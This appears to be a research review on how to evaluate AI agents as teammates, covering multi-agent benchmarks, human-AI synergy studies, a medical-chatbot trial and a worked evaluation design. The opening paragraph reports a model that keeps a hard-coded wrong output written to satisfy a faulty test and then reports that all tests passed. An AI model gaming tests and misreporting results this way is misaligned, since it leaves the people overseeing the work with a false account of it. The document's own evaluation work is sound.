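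In one takeover task, an earlier model had written a correct program but added a line to satisfy a faulty test. The line returned 9 for an input whose right answer was 0. Claude Opus 5.5 took over and pointed out that 9 was wrong, but kept the line and reported that all tests passed. GPT-6 Astra deleted the line. Frontier models passed 97% of the takeover tasks when they started the work themselves and 81% when they inherited it.

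### How much does general capability explain?

Wu and colleagues compared the teamwork scores of 17 of the models with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a public measure of ability in coding, scientific reasoning and other areas. The correlation was 0.92, so general capability accounts for about 85% of the variation in teamwork scores. The gate removes tasks that a model can't do, but models that are stronger overall still tend to be better teammates on the remaining tasks.

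Models of similar capability can still differ considerably in teamwork. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 are less than a point apart on the index, but Argon scores 11 points higher as a teammate. If we treat the two scores as independent, the 95% interval for this difference is about 6 to 17 points, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. Among the six models with the highest index values, teamwork scores tended to fall as index values rose, but six models are too few to establish a trend.

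The researchers conclude that teamwork is a distinct ability and that general capability doesn't guarantee it. The second claim is well supported, but the first is harder to establish from these comparisons because the index uses each model's highest reasoning setting, while the teamwork scores come from the lightest available. More reasoning raised the teamwork scores of five of the six models tested this way by 2.7 to 5.7 points, so the mismatch could account for some of the gaps. For the ten models with an index value at the matching setting, the correlation between the index and teamwork scores was 0.85.

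### What the solo gate leaves in

Each model attempts the alone version only once, so the gate lets through some tasks that the model can't do reliably. A model that solves a task in half of its attempts has a 50% chance of passing the gate, and if it passes, it will fail about half of the test runs even if it is a perfect teammate. This has little effect on a model that solves nearly everything, but it could noticeably lower the scores of weaker models. Running the alone version several times would largely solve the problem.

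The gate also doesn't control for every individual skill. In one initiative task, a supplier emails a purchasing team that prices will rise on Monday, and a colleague on leave has an order planned for that day. A good teammate opens the team's queue, finds the order and places it early. The alone version gives the model all the relevant facts, so it doesn't test whether the model would think to look for them. A model that fails the team version may therefore be careless about reading files rather than unwilling to help.

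Some evidence supports this explanation. In an earlier round of tests, three closed models took the initiative in 92% of runs on a quiet day but in 72% when they had more work of their own. When Kimi K3.1 Pro reasoned for longer, it used its tools less, read less of the shared workspace, and passed 27% of initiative tests instead of 52%. An evaluator could tell the two explanations apart by giving the model a solo task in which the overlooked order is its own. If the model misses its own order just as often, the failure has little to do with teamwork.

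Because of the gate, each model is also scored on its own set of tasks. Tasks that more models fail alone tend to be harder in a team too, so weak models are scored on a somewhat easier set. Wu and colleagues estimated how each model would have done on the tasks excluded from its score. Including these estimates lowered scores by at most 3.9 points and moved no model by more than one place in the ranking. When they compared every pair of entries on only the tasks both had solved alone, the higher-ranked entry won in 271 of 276 pairs. The differences between task sets therefore seem to have little effect on the ranking.

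A larger limitation is that no person takes part as a teammate. The scripts also make assumptions about what a good teammate does and how people respond. In one task, a ship's third mate has seen a new hurricane warning but hesitates to share his calculations because the captain told him off the last time he called. Urging him to call the captain doesn't work. He shares the calculations only if the model offers to make the call with him and take responsibility for it. The offer is kind, but some real sailors would share their calculations if asked directly, and others wouldn't respond to either approach.

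Wu and colleagues compared the models with people on six tasks whose source studies report human results. In one of these studies, groups of three students had to pool clues to work out who caused a car crash. Of 15 cooperative groups, 93% chose the right driver. With a helpful teammate, every frontier model and five of the seven open-weight models also chose the right driver. When the teammate went quiet, models chose the right driver in only 20% of runs. The students were never tested with a quiet teammate, so we don't know whether they would have done better.

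In the negotiations, 1 of 13 human pairs reached the best joint deal, compared with 24% of runs by frontier models. But the people were bargaining for their own points, while the models were told that the joint total counted. These comparisons are useful background, but they can't support a claim of human-level teamwork without a human reference arm.

### Coding alone and in pairs

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) is a coding benchmark in which both members of the team are candidate agents. Each of its 652 tasks is to add two new features to an existing program. In the cooperative setting, two agents each write one feature in their own copy of the code and can message each other. The evaluator then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. In the solo setting, one agent writes both features, so the total work is the same.

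Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of tasks, about half the solo rate. These models date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for current agents, but comparing paired and solo success rates is still a good way to isolate how much success drops when agents share the work.

Messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines but did not significantly raise their success rate. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use. The researchers read 50 failed attempts and attributed 42% to agents ignoring what their partner had told them about its work, 32% to broken or uncheckable promises, and 26% to poor communication, such as unanswered questions.

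Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* quotes Diyi Yang, the study's senior researcher, as saying that the key bottleneck for AI collaboration is social intelligence rather than coding skill. The results only partly support this. If pairs succeed in 25% of tasks and that is half the solo rate, a single agent fails about 50 tasks out of 100, and splitting the work between two agents adds about 25 failures. Coordination was a serious problem, but the failures of a single agent were about twice as common as those added by splitting the work.

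Khatua and colleagues also contrast the agents with human teams, which they say usually benefit from extra members. But they did not test human pairs under these conditions, and two programmers who couldn't see each other's code might also make conflicting changes. CooperBench's documentation describes an optional mode in which agents can fetch and merge each other's work. Running both modes would show how much of the loss comes from agents not seeing each other's code.

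A small gap between the solo and cooperative scores, like a small SP-XP gap, can mean that an agent does badly in both settings, as one Qwen model did. Scoring only the tasks that an agent solves alone, as Wu and colleagues do, would reduce this problem. They also use fixed teammates, which makes it clearer which model's behaviour is being tested. When two copies of one model fail together in CooperBench, the score doesn't show whether the task could have succeeded with a better partner.

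Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) also designed a test to isolate collaborative ability, using mazes of adjustable difficulty. According to Khatua and colleagues, the results likewise showed that models able to solve the mazes alone did worse when they had to collaborate.

### Mixed teams in Hanabi

Hanabi has no natural solo version, because a player who could see all the cards would be playing a different game. An evaluator can instead compare a mixed team with teams that each contain only one kind of player. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 language models in teams of two to five, mostly with copies of themselves. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, below the researchers' estimate of 18 to 23 for experienced people. Teams kept their points after losing all three lives.

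The researchers also put one Grok-3-mini agent in teams otherwise made up of o4-mini agents. In self-play, the two models had averaged 14.9 and 11.3 points across all four team sizes, and the mixed teams scored between those averages. By contrast, the self-play agents that Hu and colleagues trained did far worse with one another than with their own partners.

If two models had incompatible conventions, the mixed team would probably score below both self-play levels, as the mismatched lamp players did. We would expect a score roughly in between if each player contributed according to its skill and the conventions did not clash. The models may have learned similar ways of playing from human writing about Hanabi. They may also rely mostly on the literal content of hints, which would make them easy to combine but limit how well any team could do.

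Ramesh and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and it covers only one pair of models, with only ten games per team size. In five-player teams, replacing one o4-mini agent with Grok-3-mini raised the score by about 1.7 points. If scores vary by about 3 points from game to game, the difference between two ten-game averages has a standard error of about 1.3, so chance could easily account for much of the increase.

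Self-play scores also mix teamwork with individual skills such as memory. When the models had to keep track of the cards themselves instead of receiving the deductions from the game program, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 3.7 points, Grok-3-mini about 2.1 and o3 about 1.2. Some of Grok-3-mini's lead over o4-mini in the mixed-team experiment was therefore probably due to better record-keeping. Repeating the experiment with the deductions supplied would show how much of the lead remains.

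### Estimating both abilities at once

A gate throws away the results of tasks that a model fails alone. An alternative is to keep all the results and estimate two abilities for each person or AI system. Item response theory, which was developed for educational testing, offers a way to do this. It works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For system i and task t, a simple model is

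log-odds of success alone = θᵢ − dₜ

log-odds of success in a team = θᵢ + κᵢ − dₜ − cₜ

Here θ is solo ability, d is the task's difficulty, and c is the difficulty that teamwork adds. Collaborative ability, κ, is how much better or worse the system does in a team than its solo ability predicts. We set the average κ to zero because otherwise we could raise every κ and every c by the same amount without changing any prediction.

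Suppose two systems attempt the same tasks with the same partners:

| | Alone | In a team | Points lost | Change in log-odds | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95% | 80% | 15 | −1.56 | −0.37 |
| System B | 60% | 40% | 20 | −0.81 | +0.37 |

B loses more percentage points, but A loses more in log-odds, because its drop from 95% to 80% means it fails four times as often. Which system is the better collaborator therefore depends on the measure. Neither measure is simply correct, so an evaluator should choose one before seeing the results and always report the solo and team scores alongside κ.

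Wu and colleagues checked their ranking by fitting a related statistical model, which estimates each AI model's teamwork ability and each task's difficulty. It uses only the team tests, so it has no separate term for solo ability. An evaluator could estimate both abilities by adding results from the solo version of the tests.

In a study with people, each participant would do some tasks alone and other, comparable tasks with the AI agent. The estimates for individuals would be rough. If someone gets about half of 20 questions right alone and about half of another 20 right with a partner, the standard error is about 11 percentage points for each score and about 16 for the difference. Each participant also needs to work with several partners. If Ana works only with agent A and Ben only with agent B, no analysis can show whether Ana's team did well because of Ana, agent A, or how well the two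 suit each other.

*CollabBench (2026)* reports two scores, one for how efficiently a team completes its task and one for the quality of the interaction. It tests language models in Overcooked and a household game, with partners that have varied profiles. The two scores may still overlap, because the interaction score includes helpfulness, which depends partly on whether the agent's messages are relevant and support the task. An agent that doesn't know how to make soup in Overcooked would score badly on helpfulness as well as efficiency, however considerate it is.

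## Evaluating assistants in open-ended work with people

People use language-model assistants such as ChatGPT for work that has no fixed rules. Someone who asks for help with a report may leave out much of what they want, or work it out only after reading a first draft. The person and the assistant can talk freely, so success depends less on interpreting hints than on asking the right questions and sharing the right information. The person could also have written a decent report alone, so the assistant may have contributed little to a good one.

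### Three arms

To find out what each side contributes, an evaluator can give the same tasks to a person alone, to the AI alone, and to the two together. Call the average scores H, A and T. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish two outcomes:

improvement over the person = T − H

human-AI synergy = T − max(H, A)

Synergy is the harder standard, because the team also has to beat the AI.

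One study that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss used the same interface, the same participant pool and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of those tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Improvement over the person | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | +14 | −4 |
| Identifying birds | 81 | 73 | 90 | +9 | +9 |

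People did better with the AI than without it in both tasks, but on the hotel reviews, the AI alone would have done better than people working with it.

Suppose people follow the AI in a share x of cases, with no sense of when it is right. Their expected accuracy is then

T = (1 − x)H + xA

With the hotel reviews, x = 0.78 gives the observed 69%. Whatever the value of x, T can't exceed the better of H and A, so blind trust never produces synergy. To reach 90% with the birds, people must have relied on the AI's advice more when it was right than when it was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

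The outcome that matters depends on the available alternatives. If a website can let the AI sort its reviews unsupervised, negative synergy is a reason to do so. How much better a person does with the AI than alone is more useful to measure when the law requires a person to decide.

Estimates of max(H, A) tend to be slightly too high when evaluators pick the better arm after seeing the results. If both arms have a true average of 70 and a standard error of 3, the higher of the two results will average about 71.7.

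None of these arms includes a human partner. Suppose a person scores 60 alone, the AI scores 70 alone, and together they score 75. That is synergy, but if the same person scores 80 with a human colleague, the AI is the worse partner. Showing that an AI is a human-level partner therefore requires a reference arm in which people work with another person.

### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported all three arms. They narrowed 5,126 papers to 74, which contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. They combined different kinds of score using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means a loss of 2.3 points.

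| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creating open-ended content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

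On average, the AI helped people, but the team did worse than its better member working alone. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer did not significantly change this gap.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so few of the experiments can have involved assistants like today's. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved creating content, which is closer to ordinary work with an assistant. The average gain on those tasks could be zero, although its difference from the average on decision tasks is statistically significant. Results varied so much between experiments that the averages don't reliably predict how a particular assistant will do.

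To be included, a study had to report how the person and the AI each did alone, which excludes tasks that neither can do alone. We would most expect a team to do better than its members on those tasks.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same 74 studies and argue that most gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. A typical participant completed about 30 tasks in one session, with no practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only ten studies included conditions with that feedback.

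Synergy (g) averaged 0.12 in comparisons with feedback and −0.17 in those without, though the uncertainty range for the difference just includes zero. The gap was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with synergy at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. A likely reason is that a persuasive explanation may do no more than increase people's trust if they can't find out whether it was correct.

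The evidence is thin, however. The figure of 0.30 comes from 24 comparisons, and no study randomly assigned who got feedback, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as using easier tasks. Evaluators still have to decide how much feedback to give participants, and it makes sense to match what people would get in the intended use. Someone who checks invoices with an AI may discover its mistakes within a day, while someone who uses it to screen job applicants may never hear how the rejected ones would have done.

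### Good advice that didn't reach the patient

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of a task in which the assistant seemed likely to help. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions relevant to each scenario.

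The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK and collected 600 responses in each of four groups. Three groups used a language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally used at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Everyone chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

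| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition when working alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chose the right level of care when working alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

In each of the three groups that used a model, people named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times higher, which implies a rate of somewhat under half. The models therefore seem to have left people worse informed than their usual sources would have. The models also made no significant difference to the level of care people chose, which was right in about 43% of cases overall.

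On average, the three models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the whole scenario, but in about 69% when in conversation with people. People's answers included a relevant condition in 34.5% of cases or less, so the second drop was larger than the first.

Part of the first loss came from people leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

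The second loss came from choosing among the model's suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. People named 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's list at random.

The scoring may exaggerate this second loss. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, so someone who copied the model's whole list would have been scored correct about 69% of the time. A real patient wouldn't gain much from such a list, since two-thirds of it would be wrong.

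The 94.9% measures what the models could do alone with a case that doctors had written to be unambiguous to a professional. No patient arrives with such a text, so nobody could get that result by removing the patient. The control group is the better comparison for deciding whether to offer people a chatbot.

The comparison of level of care could easily have missed a real improvement of five percentage points. With 600 responses in each group, the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 2.9 points.

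### What newer studies add

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. The researchers expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them would also do better.

Some later work tests newer models but doesn't answer that question. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and others on written cases, some in a structured format and some in a patient's own style. As its title indicates, a model can appear to fail partly because of how the evaluator presents the case. But a person might leave things out or misread the model's answer, and written cases don't test for that, even when they are in a patient's style.

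*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between what patients say and the clear question that most evaluations start from the "preformulation gap". Doctors close this gap by asking questions. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new patients, in which the diagnosis a doctor reached from the referral letter and the patient's account matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

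An assistant can do some of this questioning too. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. It gathers background, provides health information and helps the person list questions to ask. The researchers, who work at Google, randomly assigned 802 US adults to this assistant or to an ordinary chatbot built on the same model. Clinicians who didn't know which system they were judging preferred the first assistant's results, and participants also rated it higher.

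Because both systems used the same model, this is good evidence that the way an assistant conducts a conversation affects the result. It doesn't show that people prepared better with the assistant than with no chatbot, because the study compared it only with another chatbot. Tan and colleagues also didn't measure what happened at the appointments.

They also found no significant correlation between the clinicians' ratings and the participants'. When nobody has fully stated the goal, an expert may judge whether the advice was sound while the user judges whether it answered their worry. An evaluator who collects only one kind of rating shouldn't assume it can replace the other.

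*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports that evidence on whether language models improve clinicians' diagnoses is limited and mixed, and that early randomised trials reached different results.

### Simulated users

Because studies with people are slow, many evaluators have a language model play the user. They have to check these simulated users against real people, as with human proxies in games.

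Bean and colleagues made such a check by telling GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge. They gave it a scenario and had it consult one of the three models before answering the two questions. They ran ten conversations for each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario.

| | Simulated patients | Real participants |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 60.7% | at most 34.5% |
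| Chose the right level of care | 57.3% | at most 44.2% |

Relying on the simulation would have made an evaluator far too optimistic. The simulated patients were also much too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did, while real people given the same scenario disagreed with one another.

A simulation that overestimates every score could still be useful if it showed which scenarios were hard. To test this, the researchers calculated how much the real score rose for each extra point in the simulated score. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 for the three models, so there was no sign of a relationship. For the level of care, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33.

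Those last slopes are hard to interpret. The simulated scores jumped between 0% and 100% while the real ones varied less, so the slope could be well below 1 even if the simulation had ranked the scenarios perfectly. Each slope also comes from only ten scenarios. The results give strong reason to distrust this simulated patient, which used one model and one short prompt, but a better-designed one might perform better.

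*CollabBench* tries to make simulated partners more varied. It describes players by the Big Five personality traits, such as openness and conscientiousness, each set to low, medium or high. Several language models played according to these descriptions. *CollabBench* then groups similar behaviour and turns each group into a profile, such as an anxious player who hesitates and sends many messages. It keeps the profiles that a model acted out most consistently, which experts also checked. In the benchmark, DeepSeek-V3.1 plays the partner according to one of these profiles.

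Teams did worse when the partners' personalities varied. They took 9.3% more steps in a household game, in which two players search for objects and bring them to one place, and scored 23.1% lower in Overcooked. Testing with a single standard partner might not reveal that an agent works well with a decisive partner but badly with a hesitant one.

The developers checked that players given the profiles behaved plausibly, for example that those who avoided communication did worse. When they replaced DeepSeek-V3.1 with another language model as the player, the game scores correlated at 0.82 with the original ones. This shows that the two models act out the profiles in similar ways, but the developers didn't compare the profiles with recordings of real players, so the checks don't show whether a model told to be anxious behaves like an anxious person.

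DeepSeek-V3.1 also scores how helpful, trustworthy and empathetic the tested agent is, and it is one of the tested models. If it is biased towards certain kinds of message, both its behaviour as a partner and its ratings as a judge could favour agents that write them.

A small study with 15 people gives the benchmark some support. The participants played the household game with three versions of one small model: the original, one trained only to finish quickly, and one trained both to finish quickly and to earn good ratings from the simulated partner's point of view. Both trained versions finished in fewer steps than the original. Participants described the version trained only for speed as efficient but cold, and rated the other trained version much higher.

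So training against simulated partners produced an agent that real people liked better, at least for this model and game. The study can't show whether the benchmark ranks assistants correctly. Testing that would require people to play with several models on its leaderboard.

### Building common ground

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tests whether a person and an AI come to understand each other during a task. Common ground is what both partners know and know that they share. For example, if two colleagues have agreed to call a file "the old budget", either can use the name without explaining it.

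In the puzzle, a Helper sees a pattern of four pieces and a Worker has 24 pieces, many of them similar. The Helper has to explain which pieces to use and where to put them. Each pair does a practice puzzle and then four more that use the same pieces in different patterns, so they can save effort by reusing names that worked for the pieces earlier.

Forty people each did the task with GPT-4.1 through written messages, half as Helpers and half as Workers. In half of the pairs, the Helper also received a picture of the Worker's board after each message. This made four groups of ten people.

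Earlier research on human pairs suggested what to expect. Partners who can't see the same board usually talk more to make up for it. They also shorten their descriptions as they go, and make fewer mistakes. Poelitz and colleagues found only part of this pattern:

- Pairs completed significantly more puzzles correctly when the Helper could see the board.
- Without that view, they used about as many words as the other pairs, and asked for clarification and corrected each other less.
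- Their accuracy did not improve significantly from one puzzle to the next.
- Human Helpers who could see the board used fewer words over time, but GPT-4.1 kept repeating long descriptions such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern".

People adapted to the model more than it adapted to them. As the Worker, GPT-4.1 referred to pieces by identification numbers from the program's code. Some people started using the numbers too, though they then had to remember or look up which piece each number referred to. The model could also fail to apply an earlier correction. One person told it to rotate a piece by 90 degrees and had to repeat this when the same piece came up in the next puzzle.

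A fall in the number of questions can mean that partners understand each other, or that they have given up on getting a useful answer. One person who couldn't show GPT-4.1 the board asked it whether a move was right. GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the board and went on to the next instruction. Evaluators have to look at accuracy as well to tell the two explanations apart. The pairs without a shared view asked fewer questions and also got more puzzles wrong, which suggests that they hadn't reached an understanding.

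The main weakness of the study is that no human pairs did the same task. The researchers instead compare their results with earlier studies, many of which used speech, and people may put more detail into a written message than a spoken one. Other research they cite found that people make less effort to clear up misunderstandings when they believe their partner is an AI, so the participants' expectations may explain some of the missing effort. With ten people in each group, the study could also have missed a moderate improvement over the four puzzles.

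Poelitz and colleagues say the findings apply only to GPT-4.1, and newer models may well keep track of the puzzle better. The task is still useful because it tests whether a correction lasts, which a single question and answer can't do.

### Should evaluators test teams instead?

*Position* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers rely too much on tests of AI systems working alone. Researchers commonly call a problem solved once a system working alone beats people at it. The paper says that such tests steer developers towards systems that replace workers, which may increase inequality and leave people with less control. Developers also have little reason to improve skills that the tests don't measure, such as asking good questions, showing uncertainty, and helping the user learn.

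The second half of this argument has good support. Bean and colleagues compared their results with the models' scores on medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions. Some models answered over 80% of the questions on a topic correctly, while fewer than 20% of the people using them got the corresponding scenario right. Kulveit and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Bansal and others, which found that making an AI more accurate on its own can make the team perform worse, because people find it harder to predict when the AI will be wrong.

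The economic half is more speculative. Companies would have a reason to automate work even if every benchmark tested teams, because automation can save them money. A better AI teammate can also lead to job losses. If one person with an assistant can do the work of two, an employer may keep only one.

Kulveit and colleagues propose keeping solo tests for quick screening, using simulated users to develop the system further, and testing with real people before deployment. For a first study, they suggest comparing four conditions on real problems from open-source projects: a programmer alone, the AI alone, the two working at the same time, and the two taking turns. Evaluators would measure the quality and speed of the work, and how often people were right to accept or reject the AI's suggestions. They would also test the programmers without AI before and after, to see whether their skills had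 changed.

That last measure is a valuable addition to the three arms because the team's score doesn't include the harm done by an assistant that makes someone faster today but worse at programming next year.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that studies with people are slow and expensive, but reply that researchers can share platforms and save full studies for systems close to release. Studies of short tasks can also be fairly cheap. Bean and colleagues paid each of their 1,298 participants £2.25, or about £2,900 in total, although staff time and the doctors' work would have added to that. Professionals cost more. Fifty programmers who each work for ten hours at £50 an hour would cost £25,000. The proposed middle step could save money, but only if simulated users reject the right systems, and the medical study gives reason to doubt that they always do.

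Tests with people are noisy. People differ in skill, motivation and experience with AI, so repeated studies can give different results. Kulveit and colleagues point to standard remedies such as larger samples and having each person work under several conditions. They consider skill at working with AI an especially important difference to measure. I think noise is a weaker objection to testing with people than it seems. If an assistant helps experienced users and confuses beginners, the evaluation should measure that difference, and removing people from the test would hide it.

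Results date quickly, which may be the most serious problem in practice, and Kulveit and colleagues don't address it. Bean and colleagues collected their data in eight weeks, but the paper appeared about 16 months later, when few people would still have chosen the models they tested. Evaluators can reduce the delay by keeping the scenarios, scoring rules and recruitment ready and adding a new group of participants whenever an important model comes out. They should recruit a new control group each time, because search engines and websites also change. Findings about people, such as their tendency to leave out symptoms, may last longer than findings about a model. But a newer assistant might ask for the missing details, so even those findings need retesting.

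On some tasks, a person adds nothing to the AI's performance, and an evaluator who tests only teams would miss this. If the AI scores 95 alone and 90 with a person, the evaluator might spend months trying to improve the team when the AI already does better alone. The study proposed by Kulveit and colleagues would reveal the problem because it also tests the AI alone. The right response depends on why a person is involved. Society may want someone to be accountable for a prison sentence even if that person doesn't improve the average decision, but there is less reason to require this for sorting photographs.

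A person can also be essential to one part of a task and unhelpful in another. For example, only the patient can say where it hurts, but the model may be better at deciding what to do about it. Bean and colleagues could have tested this by adding a group in which participants described their symptoms and the model chose the level of care.

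## A complete evaluation worked through

An experienced planner and a colleague plan each day's routes together at a delivery company. The company wants to know whether an AI agent could replace the experienced planner. The company, the agent and all the scores are invented, but the cost estimate uses a published rate of pay.

### The claim and the task

The person sees the orders, with their addresses, deadlines and weights. The partner sees the vans, the drivers' hours and the road closures. They have ten minutes to agree on a plan by text message. A program compares their plan with the best one possible and scores it from 0 to 100. A plan that breaks a legal limit, such as a driver's maximum hours, scores zero. In a pilot, plans that used only one side's information scored below 20, so the two have to share what they know.

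Before collecting any data, the evaluator writes down the claim that the agent is at least as good a partner on this task as an experienced human planner, for people who have not worked with the agent before. Some of the company's staff are new to planning and others have done it for years. Nobody knows the future mix of users, so the evaluator will report results for novices and experts separately.

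### Who works with whom

The study has 100 novices who have never planned deliveries and 100 experts with at least two years' experience. Everyone makes two plans alone, two with the agent and two with a human expert, in random order. Twenty other experienced planners take turns as the human expert, so the result doesn't depend on one unusually good or bad colleague.

People who plan alone get both halves of the information. The agent also plans alone with both halves, as the models did in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues. These solo scores show how well each can plan without a partner.

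The human expert is the most expensive part of the design, but without one a low score is hard to interpret. In *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026), teams of a person and an AI matched a target layout less closely than teams of two AIs, mainly because they got the proportions of the elements wrong. The paper suggests testing pairs of people to find out whether the problem comes from how language models interpret descriptions of size, since a human partner might have misunderstood them too.

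Both partners have to use the same chat window. In a small study reported in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026), ten students planned a trip with a language model on the website Poe and the same trip with another student on Slack. That was good enough for trying out a tool for reflecting on work with an AI, but in a comparison of scores, the evaluator couldn't have separated the effect of the partner from the effect of the website.

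Everyone makes the same number of plans, because otherwise a few enthusiasts can dominate the results. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) analysed public recordings of 228 people playing Hanabi with AI agents. Two people made 53% of the human plays, while the median participant played two games. The recordings also included four games in which the AI gave hints to itself, which the rules forbid. The evaluator therefore checks the pilot's records for moves that should be impossible.

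The evaluator tells participants which partner is the AI because the company's staff will know too, so the scores will include people's reactions to the label. *People escalate against a competitor labelled human and hold back* (2026) found that the 1,395 participants in an auction experiment competed harder against an opponent described as human than against one described as an optimising machine, though people may react differently to a partner than to a rival.

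Online studies also have problems that a games club wouldn't. Someone who is supposed to plan alone can open a chatbot in another tab, and a provider can update a model halfway through the study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists both among many threats to such experiments. The evaluator therefore uses one fixed version of the agent and records any text that participants paste into the planning window.

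Novices also make four plans, two with each partner, for a kind of task that the agent's developers have never seen, so that familiarity isn't mistaken for skill. These held-out tasks have two depots, and drivers can pass goods to each other on the way. The company intends to open depots like these and staff them with newcomers.

This is a harder test than keeping some tasks of a familiar kind private. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, each model's average on the private tasks was within 6 points of its average on the released ones, which suggests that the models weren't relying on memorised answers. But the private tasks cover the same eight kinds of teamwork problem as the released ones, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would handle a new kind.

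### The decision rule

Let d be the average score with the agent minus the average score with the human expert. The verdict depends on the 95% confidence interval for d.

| Verdict on the agent | 95% interval for d |
|---|---|
| Ahead of the human expert | Entirely above 0 |
| Level with the human expert | Includes 0, but entirely above −3 |
| Behind the human expert | Entirely below 0 |
| Undecided | Anything else |

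The evaluator applies the rule separately to novices, to experts and to novices on the held-out tasks. The original claim stands only if the agent is ahead or level in all three. For synergy, the evaluator compares each team with its better member working alone. The team shows synergy if the interval for the difference is entirely above 0, and no synergy if it is entirely below 0; otherwise the result is undecided.

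*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses similar categories to compare the accuracy of computer models, with a margin of 2 percentage points based on how finely the tests can measure accuracy. Here the margin is 3 points because the company estimates that this difference would mean about one late delivery a day, which it could tolerate.

The average score is the primary measure, and the share of total failures is secondary. Krishnamachari's *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises choosing the primary measure before the experiment and reporting the secondary ones even if they are unflattering.

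If the difference between a participant's averages with the two partners has a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error with 100 people is 25/√100 = 2.5. The study has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 7 points, but it is much worse at showing that two partners are equally good. Because the interval extends 4.9 points either way, the agent has to score at least about 2 points higher than the human expert in the study to count as level. An agent exactly as good as the human expert would get the verdict "undecided" about three times in four.

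### The verdicts

The agent working alone with all the information scores 74. The other averages are:

| | Alone | With a human expert | With the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 50 | 61 | 68 |
| Experts | 70 | 82 | 76 |

For simplicity, every difference between two averages has a standard error of 2.5.

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices: agent against human expert | +7 | 2.1 to 11.9 | Ahead |
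| Experts: agent against human expert | −6 | −10.9 to −1.1 | Behind |
| Novice and agent against agent alone | −6 | −10.9 to −1.1 | No synergy |
| Expert and agent against agent alone | +2 | −2.9 to 6.9 | Undecided |

The agent is a better partner than the human expert for novices but a worse one for experts, so the original claim fails. The interval for experts is wide, so the true loss could be 1 or 2 points, which the company would accept, or more than 10.

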